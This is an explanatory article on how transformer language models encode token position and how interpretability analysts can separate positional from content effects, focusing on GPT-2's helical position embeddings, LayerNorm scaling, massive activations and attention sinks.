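# Handling positional information when interpreting transformer residual streams

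## How a transformer represents position

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). When used as a language model, it gives a probability for each token that could come next. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to that vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network carries out, search the vector for information about the text's content, such as whether a word is a name or a sentence is in French. The vector often also encodes the token's position in the sequence. "Bank" as the tenth token and "bank" as the six-hundredth can therefore have quite different vectors even when the word means the same thing in both places, and an analyst can mistake an effect of position for an effect of content.

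How serious the problem is depends first on how the model receives position. GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 and closely studied by interpretability researchers, writes position directly into the residual stream. Most newer models do not write it there directly.

### The parts of the network

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that the model looks up for each word in its vocabulary) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and then a small feedforward network, the MLP. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

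$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attention}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}_i^{l}$$

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. A position vector added before the first layer is therefore still available many layers later.

Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. It runs in several parallel units, the heads. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ by a dot product, which gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

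$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that carries the result back into the residual stream. A token in a language model must not draw on later tokens. In *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) enforce this with a causal mask, which sets every score with $j > i$ to minus infinity and so makes its weight zero. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws from, and values determine what it takes from them. Position can affect which tokens a head draws from without entering what it takes, and most of the differences between position schemes lie in which of these position affects.

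The MLP processes each token separately, using the same weights at every position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each MLP neuron as a pattern detector that takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a learned direction and applies a nonlinear function to the result. So a neuron can respond to position only if the vector it receives contains positional information.

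Attention layers and MLPs do not read the raw stream. In modern models a normalisation step, LayerNorm, comes first. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Some models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which omits the mean subtraction. The division makes it harder to separate position from content because it scales the whole vector at once, so the size of the positional part after LayerNorm depends on everything else in the stream. The same position vector comes out smaller when added to a large token embedding than to a small one, so no fixed correction after normalisation removes it exactly.

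A feature, in the sense used here, is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input. To measure the feature one takes the dot product of the stream with that direction. Models appear to represent far more properties than the stream has dimensions, and researchers therefore often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds each residual-stream vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary:

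$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{with most } f_k = 0$$

Each dictionary entry is a latent with an activation $f_k$ and a decoder direction $d_k$. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It has no term that distinguishes meaning from position, so if position accounts for much of the vector, some latents will reconstruct that part.

### Why attention needs a position signal

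Without a position signal and without a mask, attention cannot tell one word order from another. The scores depend only on the contents of the two vectors, and a weighted sum is the same in whatever order one adds the terms. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, puts this in one line. If $X$ has one row per token and $P$ is any matrix that reorders the rows, then

$$\text{Attn}(PX) = P\,\text{Attn}(X)$$

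Without positional encodings or a causal mask, shuffling a transformer's input tokens shuffles its outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. For example, "bites" gets the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The MLPs cannot fix this because they process each token separately. This is a problem for next-token prediction. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) works through a case in which swapping the first two of four tokens does not change the output at the fourth.

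The loss is large in practice too. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words, a task with no causal mask, so attention runs in both directions. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned position embeddings and 147.18 with no position signal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text; a model that always chose evenly among four words would score 4.

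*Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that a causal mask breaks the symmetry. In a single masked layer, the last token still sums over the same set of earlier tokens, whatever their order. But that layer also changes the earlier tokens' vectors in a way that depends on order. In "dog bites man", the vector for "bites" takes in information from "dog" but not from "man", and the reverse is true in "man bites dog". From the second layer on, a later token that attends to "bites" therefore receives a different value in the two cases.

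### Where position can enter

The oldest scheme is to add a vector for each position to the token embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sines and cosines of different wavelengths. They also tried learned vectors and found nearly identical results. GPT-2 uses learned ones, the 1,024 rows of a matrix $W_{pos}$, so that a token $t_i$ at position $i$ starts out as

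$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + W_{pos}[i]$$

An additive position embedding adds a position vector $W_{pos}[i]$ to the token embedding $W_E[t_i]$, so every component that reads the residual stream reads their sum. Li notes that, leaving LayerNorm aside, the first layer's query therefore splits into a token part and a position part, $q_i = W_E[t_i]\,W_Q + W_{pos}[i]\,W_Q$, and that the keys and values split the same way.

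An experiment in *Shortformer* (2020) gives some idea of how firmly position then sits in the vectors. The model there, with 247 million parameters and sinusoidal embeddings, had a perplexity of 18.65 on text from Wikipedia. A version that stored its vectors from one stretch of text and reused them as context for the next, where they stood at other positions, got 41.59, because each stored vector still carried its old position. The remedy was to leave the stream alone and add the position vector $p_i$ only on the way into the queries and keys of each layer:

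$$q_i = (x_i + p_i)W_Q, \qquad k_j = (x_j + p_j)W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

This change let the model reuse its stored vectors, and the best version reached 17.85. Without the storage, the change made the result slightly worse, 19.35 against 18.65. Elhage and colleagues used a similar mechanism in the small models they analyzed. No position vector entered the residual stream in those models, so intuitions from that work may not carry over to GPT-2.

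Rotary embedding (RoPE) reaches the same end by rotation. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the dot product combines a query at position $i$ with a key at position $j$, only the difference of the two angles survives. For one pair of coordinates with rotation speed $\theta$, where $R(\phi)$ is a rotation by the angle $\phi$:

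$$s_{ij} \propto q_i^{\top} R\big((j-i)\,\theta\big)\, k_j$$

*Translution* (2025) writes out the scheme step by step, with no position in either the input embedding or the values. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (Lévy, Videau and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE the default in modern language models. Its proposed replacement makes some rotation angles depend on the content of the text, but it too acts only on queries and keys.

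ALiBi (attention with linear biases), from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, does away with position vectors altogether and subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i - j), \qquad j \le i$$

The slope $m$ is fixed for each head. In a model with eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 down to 1/256. At a distance of ten tokens, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 5 from the score, which cuts a token's weight before normalisation to less than one per cent of its original value. The head with the shallowest slope reduces that weight by about four per cent. T5, a language model from Google, adds a learned number for each range of distances instead of subtracting a linear penalty. Strictly speaking, both methods adjust the score after the dot product and leave the query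 and key vectors unchanged, although Press and colleagues describe them as giving position to the queries and keys.

Finally, a model can do with the causal mask and nothing else:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ for } j > i$$

If all the permitted scores are equal, each weight is $1/i$, so the weights alone reflect how many tokens came before, and a trained model can use this. How well it does so is less clear. Haviv and colleagues found that the mask alone did almost as well as learned position embeddings, with perplexities of 13.10 and 13.05 respectively at 1.3 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens. Lévy and colleagues, with models of one billion parameters, measured a perplexity of 21.0 for the mask alone and 17.2 to 17.5 for the schemes that kept a position signal. They tested on tokens 2,000 to 4,000 of long books after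 training on web text, so either the greater length or the change of material could explain the larger gap. The gap Haviv and colleagues measured grew from 0.05 to 0.15 when the sequences doubled to 2,048 tokens, which weakly suggests that length contributes.

One older design does not fit the pattern of keeping position away from the values. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes a transformer that learns a vector for each relative distance, up to a limit, and adds it to the key and, in the full version, to the value as well:

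$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,\big(v_j + a^{V}_{j-i}\big)\Big) W_O$$

The attention head then writes information about distance into the residual stream along with the rest of its output. A relative position scheme therefore doesn't guarantee that the stream is free of positional information.

The table lists which parts of the computation each scheme gives positional information to directly, meaning by the design of the arithmetic and before any training.

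| Scheme | Queries | Keys | Values | MLPs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive position embedding (GPT-2, GPT-3) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position vectors added to queries and keys only | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| RoPE | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| ALiBi and the T5 bias | no (score only) | no (score only) | no | no | no |
| Relative vectors added to keys and values | no | yes | yes | yes, through the stream | yes, through the attention output |
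| Causal mask alone | no | no | no | no | no |

The residual stream can still contain positional information when the last column is "no". A head that favours nearby tokens, or averages over all the tokens so far, writes an output that varies with position, and the MLPs above it can use this variation.

### One token, two vectors

A toy case with three dimensions is enough to show what can go wrong. Let the embedding of "bank" be $(2, 1, 0)$, and let the position vectors be $(0, 0, 2)$ at position 10 and $(0, 0, -2)$ at position 600. The numbers are invented, and a real model does not keep content and position so neatly in separate coordinates. Under the additive scheme "bank" enters the first layer as

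$$x_{10} = (2, 1, 2), \qquad x_{600} = (2, 1, -2)$$

Suppose an analyst uses the direction $(1, 0, 0.25)$ as a detector for "bank" that fires when the dot product exceeds 1.8. At position 10 the dot product is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, so the detector fires. At position 600 it is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the detector does not fire. The content contributes 2 at both positions, enough to pass the threshold by itself. RMSNorm would not help because both vectors have length 3, so it would shrink them by the same factor.

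Position is useful to the model. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models typically had a few heads devoted mainly to position, such as one that attends to the current or previous token. Analysts make three kinds of mistake in interpreting this information.

An analyst can mistake a position effect for a response to meaning. Headlines and salutations come early in a text, so a direction that responds to early positions will activate on them, and its strongest examples will look like evidence for a "headline" feature. In the toy model, for example, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ responds to any word at position 10. If a direction doesn't respond to the same headline when five hundred tokens of other text come before it, the "headline" label was probably wrong.

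Shared position also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a second word has the embedding $(-1, 2, 0)$, its cosine with the embedding of "bank" is 0. When both words are at position 10, the cosine rises to 4/9, or 0.44. The cosine of "bank" at position 10 with "bank" at position 600 is only 1/9, or 0.11. The cosine is therefore four times as high for two unrelated words at the same position as for the same word at these two positions. An analyst who clusters such vectors will group them by position and may mistake those groups for groups of meanings.

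The remaining error is to find a real feature that holds only at the positions sampled. The "bank" detector above does pick out something about content, but an analyst who set its threshold on the first hundred tokens of each text might see it work every time there, and it would still fail at position 600. Adding more texts of the same length would not reveal this failure, so the sample has to include later positions.

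## The position vectors of GPT-2

In GPT-2, the residual stream of a token $t$ at position $i$ begins as $x_i^{0} = W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i]$. In the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, $W_E$ has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $W_{pos}$ has 1,024 rows, numbered 0 to 1,023, one for each position in the longest input the model accepts. Each row of either matrix has 768 entries. Nothing in the architecture links row 200 of $W_{pos}$ to row 201. The rows start as random numbers and training adjusts them separately, so any order among them is learned.

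Most current models, including LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, use RoPE and add no position vectors, as Luo and Love (2025) note in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*. Researchers still study GPT-2 in part because they can read its position vectors straight from the weights. Two examples are *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) and Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which points out that a rotary model has no matrix of position vectors to read. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, say that learned absolute position vectors allowed them to separate token and position effects. They also argue that a model need not be state of the art to be worth analyzing. That seems fair, but findings about $W_{pos}$ concern only one older family of models.

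### A helix in a few dimensions

The rows of $W_{pos}$ lie close to a smooth curve. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the rows vary most. In GPT-2 small, the top three directions account for about 90 per cent of the variance among the rows, excluding position 0. Plotted in those three directions, the rows form a helix, with neighbouring positions next to each other. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) credits the observation to Scherlis in 2022 and Yedidia in 2023, and also finds the pattern in vectors from the model's intermediate layers.

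The same shape is visible in single coordinates of the vectors. Among the coordinates that vary most with position, some rise or fall almost in a straight line from the start of the context to the end. Others go up and down in a wave that repeats about every 512 positions, and the waves start at different phases. The straight lines give the axis of the helix and the waves give its turns, of which there are about two. In idealised form, with radius $r$, rise $c$ per position and $\omega = 2\pi/512$:

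$$p(i) \approx (r\cos\omega i,\; r\sin\omega i,\; c\,i)$$

The fit is worst for the first hundred or so positions, which spread out in directions of their own. Leaving them out substantially raises the share of variance in the top three directions. Measured by the singular values of $W_{pos}$, which give how much of the matrix lies along each direction, about 30 directions capture nearly all of it. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) plots the spectrum of GPT-2's token matrix, $W_E$, which has a few large values above a broad bulk that closely follows the curve expected of random noise, so tokens use most of the 768 dimensions.

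A small number of directions can still encode position precisely. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) fitted a linear regression that predicts a position from its vector, using the first 512 rows. On held-out rows, the average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2 and 34.14 for BERT, an older Google model that fills in hidden words. The regression had more inputs than training rows, so it could have matched those rows exactly whatever they contained. The low error on held-out rows is better evidence, and it shows that GPT-2's vectors change smoothly enough for a linear rule to locate rows left out of the fit.

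The share of variance a direction carries does not reliably indicate how much the model depends on it. Wang deleted the two largest principal directions of $W_{pos}$ from the residual stream at the input of every layer. In GPT-2 small, this removed 31.3 per cent of the model's ability to copy from a repeated random sequence and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.4 nats. In the medium and large models, it removed only about 2 per cent of the copying ability and raised the loss by 0.1 nats or less. Those models must get most of the positional information needed for copying from other directions.

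The vectors vary less in length than in direction. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted the norms for the small, medium and large models and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. Kamoda and colleagues measured the variance of each row's entries, which is the quantity LayerNorm uses, and found it constant at most positions in the small model. The variance is far higher in row 0, which matters for the attention sink at the first token, and far lower in row 1,023. They suggest this last row probably received little training signal because the model never had to predict a token after the last position.

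### How separate the position and token vectors are

GPT-2's token and position vectors mostly point in different directions, which limits how much adding them mixes the two kinds of information. Gibson reports a maximum cosine of 0.15 between any token vector and any position vector, and that maximum comes from a glitch token, which is not typical of the vocabulary.

Small cosines alone are weak evidence. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and among fifty million independent pairs, about the number of token-position pairs here, the largest would be near 0.2, so chance might produce a maximum of 0.15. Comparing whole subspaces gives better evidence. The top 30 directions of $W_{pos}$ line up with the directions that $W_E$ uses least, which would not happen by chance.

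The separation even shows up in individual coordinates, where GPT-2 small comes close to storing position and token in separate entries of the vector. Keeping only the 60 coordinates of $W_{pos}$ that carry the most positional information, and setting the rest to zero, leaves the model's loss almost unchanged. Removing token information from the 30 or so most positional coordinates lowers the loss slightly, provided the output matrix, which normally shares its weights with $W_E$, stays the same.

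The heads and neurons that read the stream also treat position differently from tokens. For each one, Wang computed how closely the directions it reads match the directions that $W_{pos}$ writes, and compared the match with chance. The heads in layers 1 and 2 read $W_{pos}$ more than chance would predict, while almost all other heads, including those in layer 0, read it less. Yet Kamoda and colleagues found that the purely positional terms contribute strongly to the attention weights in layer 0. Wang's score can miss this because it averages over everything a head reads, and a head can be very sensitive to two or three position directions while most of its capacity goes to tokens.

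### Other models with learned position vectors

The helix is common in GPT-2 models, but not all models with learned position vectors have one. All five GPT-2 models retrained at Stanford show a clear helix, as do three of OpenAI's four. The exception is GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest. The Stanford helices are less regular, make more turns, and have less of their variance in the top three directions. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a helix in a small model with no MLPs, so the shape does not depend on MLPs. The first and last rows are odd in that model too, and the norms start high and then level off.

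Luo and Love studied more model families by computing the cosine between every pair of position vectors and averaging it by the distance between positions. A helix gives a periodic curve, because points one full turn apart are similar again. A curve that isn't periodic is therefore evidence against a helix, though a periodic curve doesn't prove there is one.

| Model | Training text | Similarity by distance |
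|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | web text | periodic |
| OPT-350M | general text | periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT-125M, and OPT from 1.3B up | general text | no GPT-2-like periodic pattern |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | academic papers | periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | academic papers | closer to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | periodic, unlike GPT-2 of similar size |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | Python code | different from both CodeParrot 110M and GPT-2 of the same size |
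| GPT-2 124M, retrained | neuroscience articles | weak decline up to about 450 tokens |

Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the 350M OPT model has it and the next smaller and next larger OPT models do not. The model in the last row of the table is the hardest for any general theory to explain, because it has the same architecture as GPT-2 small and differs only in its training. Analysts working with another model that has learned position vectors should therefore plot its $W_{pos}$ before assuming a helix.

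### Conjectures about the helix

The explanation that comes up most often is that a helix makes relative distance easy to compute. On a helix, moving $k$ positions is the same operation everywhere, a rotation by $\omega k$ and a shift of $ck$ along the axis. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* suggests that a head can then look back a few positions with one transformation that serves for all positions. In the plane of the rotation, a head that turns its query by the right angle gets a score of

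$$s_{ij} \propto r^2\cos\big(\omega(i - j - k)\big)$$

which is highest at the token $k$ places back. If the vectors lay on a straight line through the origin, the corresponding score would be proportional to $i \cdot j$. A head could use it to prefer later or earlier tokens but not to pick out a distance.

The main turns of the helix can steer a head towards a region of the text, but attending to exactly the previous token probably relies on the smaller directions as well. With a period of 512, the cosine falls by only 0.2 per cent within five positions of its peak, so the head would have to multiply it by about 370 to give the peak twice the attention weight of a token five places away. Kamoda and colleagues found related evidence in the first layer. One positional term rises steadily with position, which favours the latest tokens that the causal mask allows. Another term oscillates, but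 in the heads they plot, the oscillation almost disappears after the softmax. The axis of the helix therefore seems to affect attention more than the turns do in that layer.

Another conjecture involves LayerNorm, which rescales every vector to a standard size, so position vectors that differed only in length would become hard to tell apart. Training may have to curl the curve up to keep 1,024 vectors a reasonable distance apart without letting any grow long. The steady norms that Gibson measured fit this idea, but they would also fit other curves on a sphere. A related suggestion is that dropout, which randomly deletes entries during training, would favour storing the same few curves redundantly across many coordinates.

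Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations are useful or an artefact of training. They doubt that the oscillations reflect the hierarchical structure of text, since the peaks do not align across model sizes and architectures. A parallel in a more recent model favours usefulness. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, yet it represents the running character count on curved, low-dimensional surfaces, which its attention heads then transform. This suggests that curves are convenient for counting in neural networks, but it is not evidence about GPT-2. A direct test would be to train a copy of GPT-2 with its position vectors confined to a straight line and see what it fails to learn.

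### Keeping the two terms apart

None of this uncertainty about the cause prevents an analyst from using the weights. The simplest step is to carry the token term and the position term through a calculation separately. Take any direction $d$ in the first residual stream that someone proposes as a feature. Its dot product with the stream is

$$x_i^{0}\cdot d = W_E[t]\cdot d \;+\; W_{pos}[i]\cdot d$$

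Computing the second term takes 1,024 dot products and no text. A plot of this term against $i$ shows how far position alone can move the reading, and would have exposed the faulty "bank" detector immediately. The same method works for a head's output. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that, for a single token type in layer 0, a head's output varies only through $W_{pos}[i]\,W_V W_O$. This is strictly true only if the LayerNorm scale is the same at every position.

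Part of every row of $W_{pos}$ is the same at all positions and so carries no positional information. The analyst can move this part, the mean row $\bar p$, into the token term:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{i} W_{pos}[i], \qquad x_i^{0} = \big(W_E[t] + \bar p\big) + \big(W_{pos}[i] - \bar p\big)$$

The second bracket is the positional mean at layer 0 if the choice of token does not depend on position. In later layers, one has to estimate positional means from text. The average should run over the positions in use. For texts of 128 tokens, this means averaging the first 128 rows, whose vectors also differ most from the rest.

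Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this split to prove accuracy bounds for one-layer, one-head transformers that output the largest of four integers. The answer always came from the last position, so they could add that position's vector to every possible query token and treat the sum as a fixed property of the token. Deleting the position-dependent part of the attention scores left average accuracy essentially unchanged, at 0.9993 against 0.9992. The largest of four numbers is the same in any order, so a model can do this task well without positional information. GPT-2's predictions do depend on position, so dropping the second bracket from an analysis of GPT-2 changes the model being analyzed.

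### The shared LayerNorm scale

The split is exact in the residual stream but not in what the first attention layer reads. Kamoda and colleagues write the input to that layer, after moving the linear parts of LayerNorm elsewhere, as

$$\tilde x_i = \frac{W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i]}{\sigma(t,i)} = \frac{W_E[t]}{\sigma(t,i)} + \frac{W_{pos}[i]}{\sigma(t,i)}$$

where, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

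$$\sigma(t,i)^2 = \text{Var}(W_E[t]) + \text{Var}(W_{pos}[i]) + 2\,\text{Cov}(W_E[t], W_{pos}[i])$$

The variances and the covariance are taken over the 768 entries. The token term and the position term have the same denominator, which depends on both the token and the position, so each term also depends on both.

Two properties of GPT-2's vectors keep this coupling small. The covariance is small on average, by Kamoda and colleagues' measurement 46 times smaller than the variance of a token vector. And the variance of the position vectors hardly changes from one position to the next, apart from the exceptions at the ends. With vectors that are nearly orthogonal and a nearly constant position norm $C$, Gibson derives

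$$\big|W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i]\big| \approx \sqrt{|W_E[t]|^2 + C^2}$$

The right-hand side still depends on the token but no longer on position, so the token term hardly varies with position, while the position term still varies with the token. Kamoda and colleagues found that rare tokens have higher-variance embeddings, with a rank correlation of $-0.63$ between variance and frequency. The same position vector is therefore weaker after LayerNorm on a rare word than on a common one. An analyst could mistake this effect for a head that uses position only on common words.

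Many analyses avoid the problem by treating $\sigma$ as constant. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, $\sigma$ stays between about 0.15 and 0.175, so a single value in the middle of that range is wrong by at most 8 per cent. The size of the position term differs by 17 per cent between the two extremes. The approximation is good enough for ranking tokens by their effect on a head or seeing the overall shape of an attention pattern.

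Using a single value of $\sigma$ is less safe when a small relative error in the scale produces a large absolute one. An attention weight depends on the exponential of a score, so the same percentage error matters more when the score is large. For first-layer heads that average over recent text, the positional part of the score (the exponent, after scaling) is about 0 for a query near position 500 and about 5 near position 1,000. A 15 per cent error in the scale has almost no effect near position 500, but near position 1,000 it shifts the exponent by 0.75 and can double a weight. MLP neurons also respond to the absolute size of their input, so threshold calculations are sensitive to the scale. Positions 0 and 1,023 need their own values of $\sigma$. In later layers the scale depends on everything the earlier layers have written, so the range of 0.15 to 0.175 no longer applies.

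When precision matters, the analyst can compute $\sigma(t,i)$ without running the model, because in layer 0 it depends only on one token and one position.

### What TransformerLens folds away

Much of this work goes through TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting GPT-style models, which rewrites the weights when it loads them. The library merges LayerNorm's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ into the matrix $W$ and bias $b$ that read the result:

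$$W' = \text{diag}(\gamma)\,W, \qquad b' = b + \beta W$$

It also centers each vector that a component writes to the stream by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries from every entry. LayerNorm would have removed this mean anyway, so the model's predictions do not change. This effectively removes one of the stream's 768 dimensions, the direction in which all entries are equal.

The rewriting makes the weights easier to read because one matrix now represents the whole linear path from the stream into a head. The division by $\sigma$ remains, since $\sigma$ depends on the input and cannot be absorbed into a fixed matrix, so the rewriting does not reduce the coupling between token and position.

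The rewriting does not remove positional information. TransformerLens centres each row of $W_{pos}$ across its 768 entries, which does not subtract the mean row $\bar p$, the average across the 1,024 positions. Both $\bar p$ and the helix remain after loading. An analyst who wants to fold $\bar p$ into the token term has to do so separately. The library's centring also slightly changes norms and cosines, so anyone comparing a measurement with a published one should check whether both used the rewritten weights.

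### Fixing, averaging and shifting the position

To list the tokens that most excite a neuron or head, the analyst has to choose a position for them. The analyst can use a fixed, ordinary position such as 400 and check the result at a second one. Using the mean row $\bar p$ distorts the scale, although it looks more neutral. Vectors on opposite sides of a helix partly cancel, so their mean is shorter than a typical row. In the toy case, the two position vectors for "bank" average to zero, which leaves $(2, 1, 0)$ with length 2.24, whereas both real vectors have length 3. Normalisation would then make the content about a third larger than it is at either position. The analyst can avoid this by normalising at each position before averaging, or by keeping $\bar p$ in the numerator and taking $\sigma$ from real positions.

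The complementary experiment keeps the text fixed and changes its position. GPT-2 looks up its position vectors by number, and standard software lets the user supply the numbers. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) gives code that runs "The capital of France is" with every position number raised by 10. The tokens and the distances between them stay the same, and the model just uses different rows of $W_{pos}$. A feature that represents content should give nearly the same reading at each shift. If the reading changes with the shift, it partly measures position.

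*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) shifted the positions of three short prompts in GPT-2, the one about France and two on literary themes, and found that the most likely next token stayed the same for moderate shifts. This invariance was weaker than in models with RoPE. Three prompts are a small sample, and the model's internal activations can change a lot even when the top prediction doesn't, so an analyst still needs to test the feature itself.

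A shifted text also differs from anything in training, because it starts at position 10 with nothing before it and so never uses row 0. Since that row is unusual, a change in the reading may come from its absence rather than from the shift. Keeping a BOS token at position 0 and shifting only the tokens after it restores the row, but introduces a jump in position numbers that did not occur in training.

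## The first token

In GPT-2, the vector at position 0 grows far longer than the others, and it contains no information about the text beyond its own token. Part of the difference comes from row 0 of $W_{pos}$, which is unusual, but most of it arises inside the network. In the small model of *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, row 0 has negative dot products with nearby rows, while other neighbouring rows have positive dot products with each other.

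### Position 0 and the causal mask

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. A softmax over a single score gives 1 whatever the score is, so queries and keys have no effect at position 0, and each head $h$ passes on the token's own value. Writing $N$ for LayerNorm and leaving out biases:

$$a_{00} = \frac{e^{s_{00}}}{e^{s_{00}}} = 1, \qquad \text{Attention}_0^{l} = \sum_h N(x_0^{l-1})\,W_V^{h}\,W_O^{h}$$

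The MLP's input therefore also depends only on position 0. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, call position 0 a closed dynamical system because its starting embedding determines its vector at every layer. They studied models with RoPE, but the argument relies only on the causal mask, so it also holds for GPT-2, where the starting embedding includes row 0 of $W_{pos}$. If every text begins with the same BOS token, position 0 has one fixed vector per layer, and running the model once on that token alone gives all of them.

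### How long the vector gets

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* measured the norm at position 0 by feeding every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to GPT-2 and to LLaMa-7B. In both models the average norm was low in the first layers, very high in the middle and low again at the end. At other positions, measured on passages from old books, the norm rose gradually and then jumped in the last block. The paper names GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but describes a model with 12, so the GPT-2 results are probably from GPT-2 small.

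The blog post *the curious case of the bos token* found that in GPT-2 small, entry 447 of the vector at position 0 reaches about 3,000. Most of the increase comes from the MLP in layer 2, and the norm of the whole vector must be at least as large as this entry. At ordinary positions, the standard deviation of the entries grows from about 2 after layer 0 to nearly 16 after layer 11, which corresponds to norms of about 55 and 440. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of an ordinary token grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, roughly fivefold in all. The norm at position 0 rises sharply in the first few layers, levels off and shrinks after layer 35.

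The figure of 3,000 is specific to OpenAI's released weights. When the same blogger continued training them, the largest entry fell to about 1,000, possibly because the optimizer restarted without its accumulated state. The entry is therefore worth measuring again in any fine-tuned or retrained copy.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "massive activation" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* for a residual stream entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the starting token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur at the first full stop or line break, and the largest has a magnitude of about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

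When a vector contains a massive activation, LayerNorm makes the vector's other entries very small. If one entry is 3,000 and the rest are small, LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation of about $3000/\sqrt{768} \approx 108$. The large entry becomes about 28, and an entry of 2 becomes 0.02. In an ordinary vector with a standard deviation of 4, the same entry of 2 would become 0.5. From layer 3 until the large entry shrinks, GPT-2's heads and MLPs therefore receive almost the same input from position 0, whichever word is there.

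To test whether the model depends on these values, Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did not hurt performance. Setting the massive activations to their average values left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The model therefore depends on the values but not on how they vary from text to text, so they act as a constant, like the bias term in a linear layer. An analyst who wants to neutralise position 0 should replace its large entries with their averages, not with zeros.

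### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its content. In GPT-2 small, later positions often give more than half of their attention to the first token. Sun and colleagues credit the observation to 2023 work by Xiao and others on models that process endless streams of text. *The curious case of the bos token* reports that those models broke down once the first few positions dropped out of the store of past keys and values.

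The sink depends on the direction of the key at position 0. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, this key is shorter than keys elsewhere, which would work against the sink. But from layer 4 onwards, nearly all queries point towards the part of the key that comes from entry 447, and keys at later positions mostly point away from that part. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA2-7B, where scores are mostly negative between ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. The softmax turns these scores into a large difference in attention. If the first token scores 1 and twenty others score −3 each, the first token receives 73 per cent of the attention.

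Slightly enlarging entry 447 after LayerNorm raised attention to the first token in 99.9 per cent of cases across all heads and positions in layers 4 to 11. This is good evidence that the entry drives the attention sink in the released model, although the test used only one short prompt.

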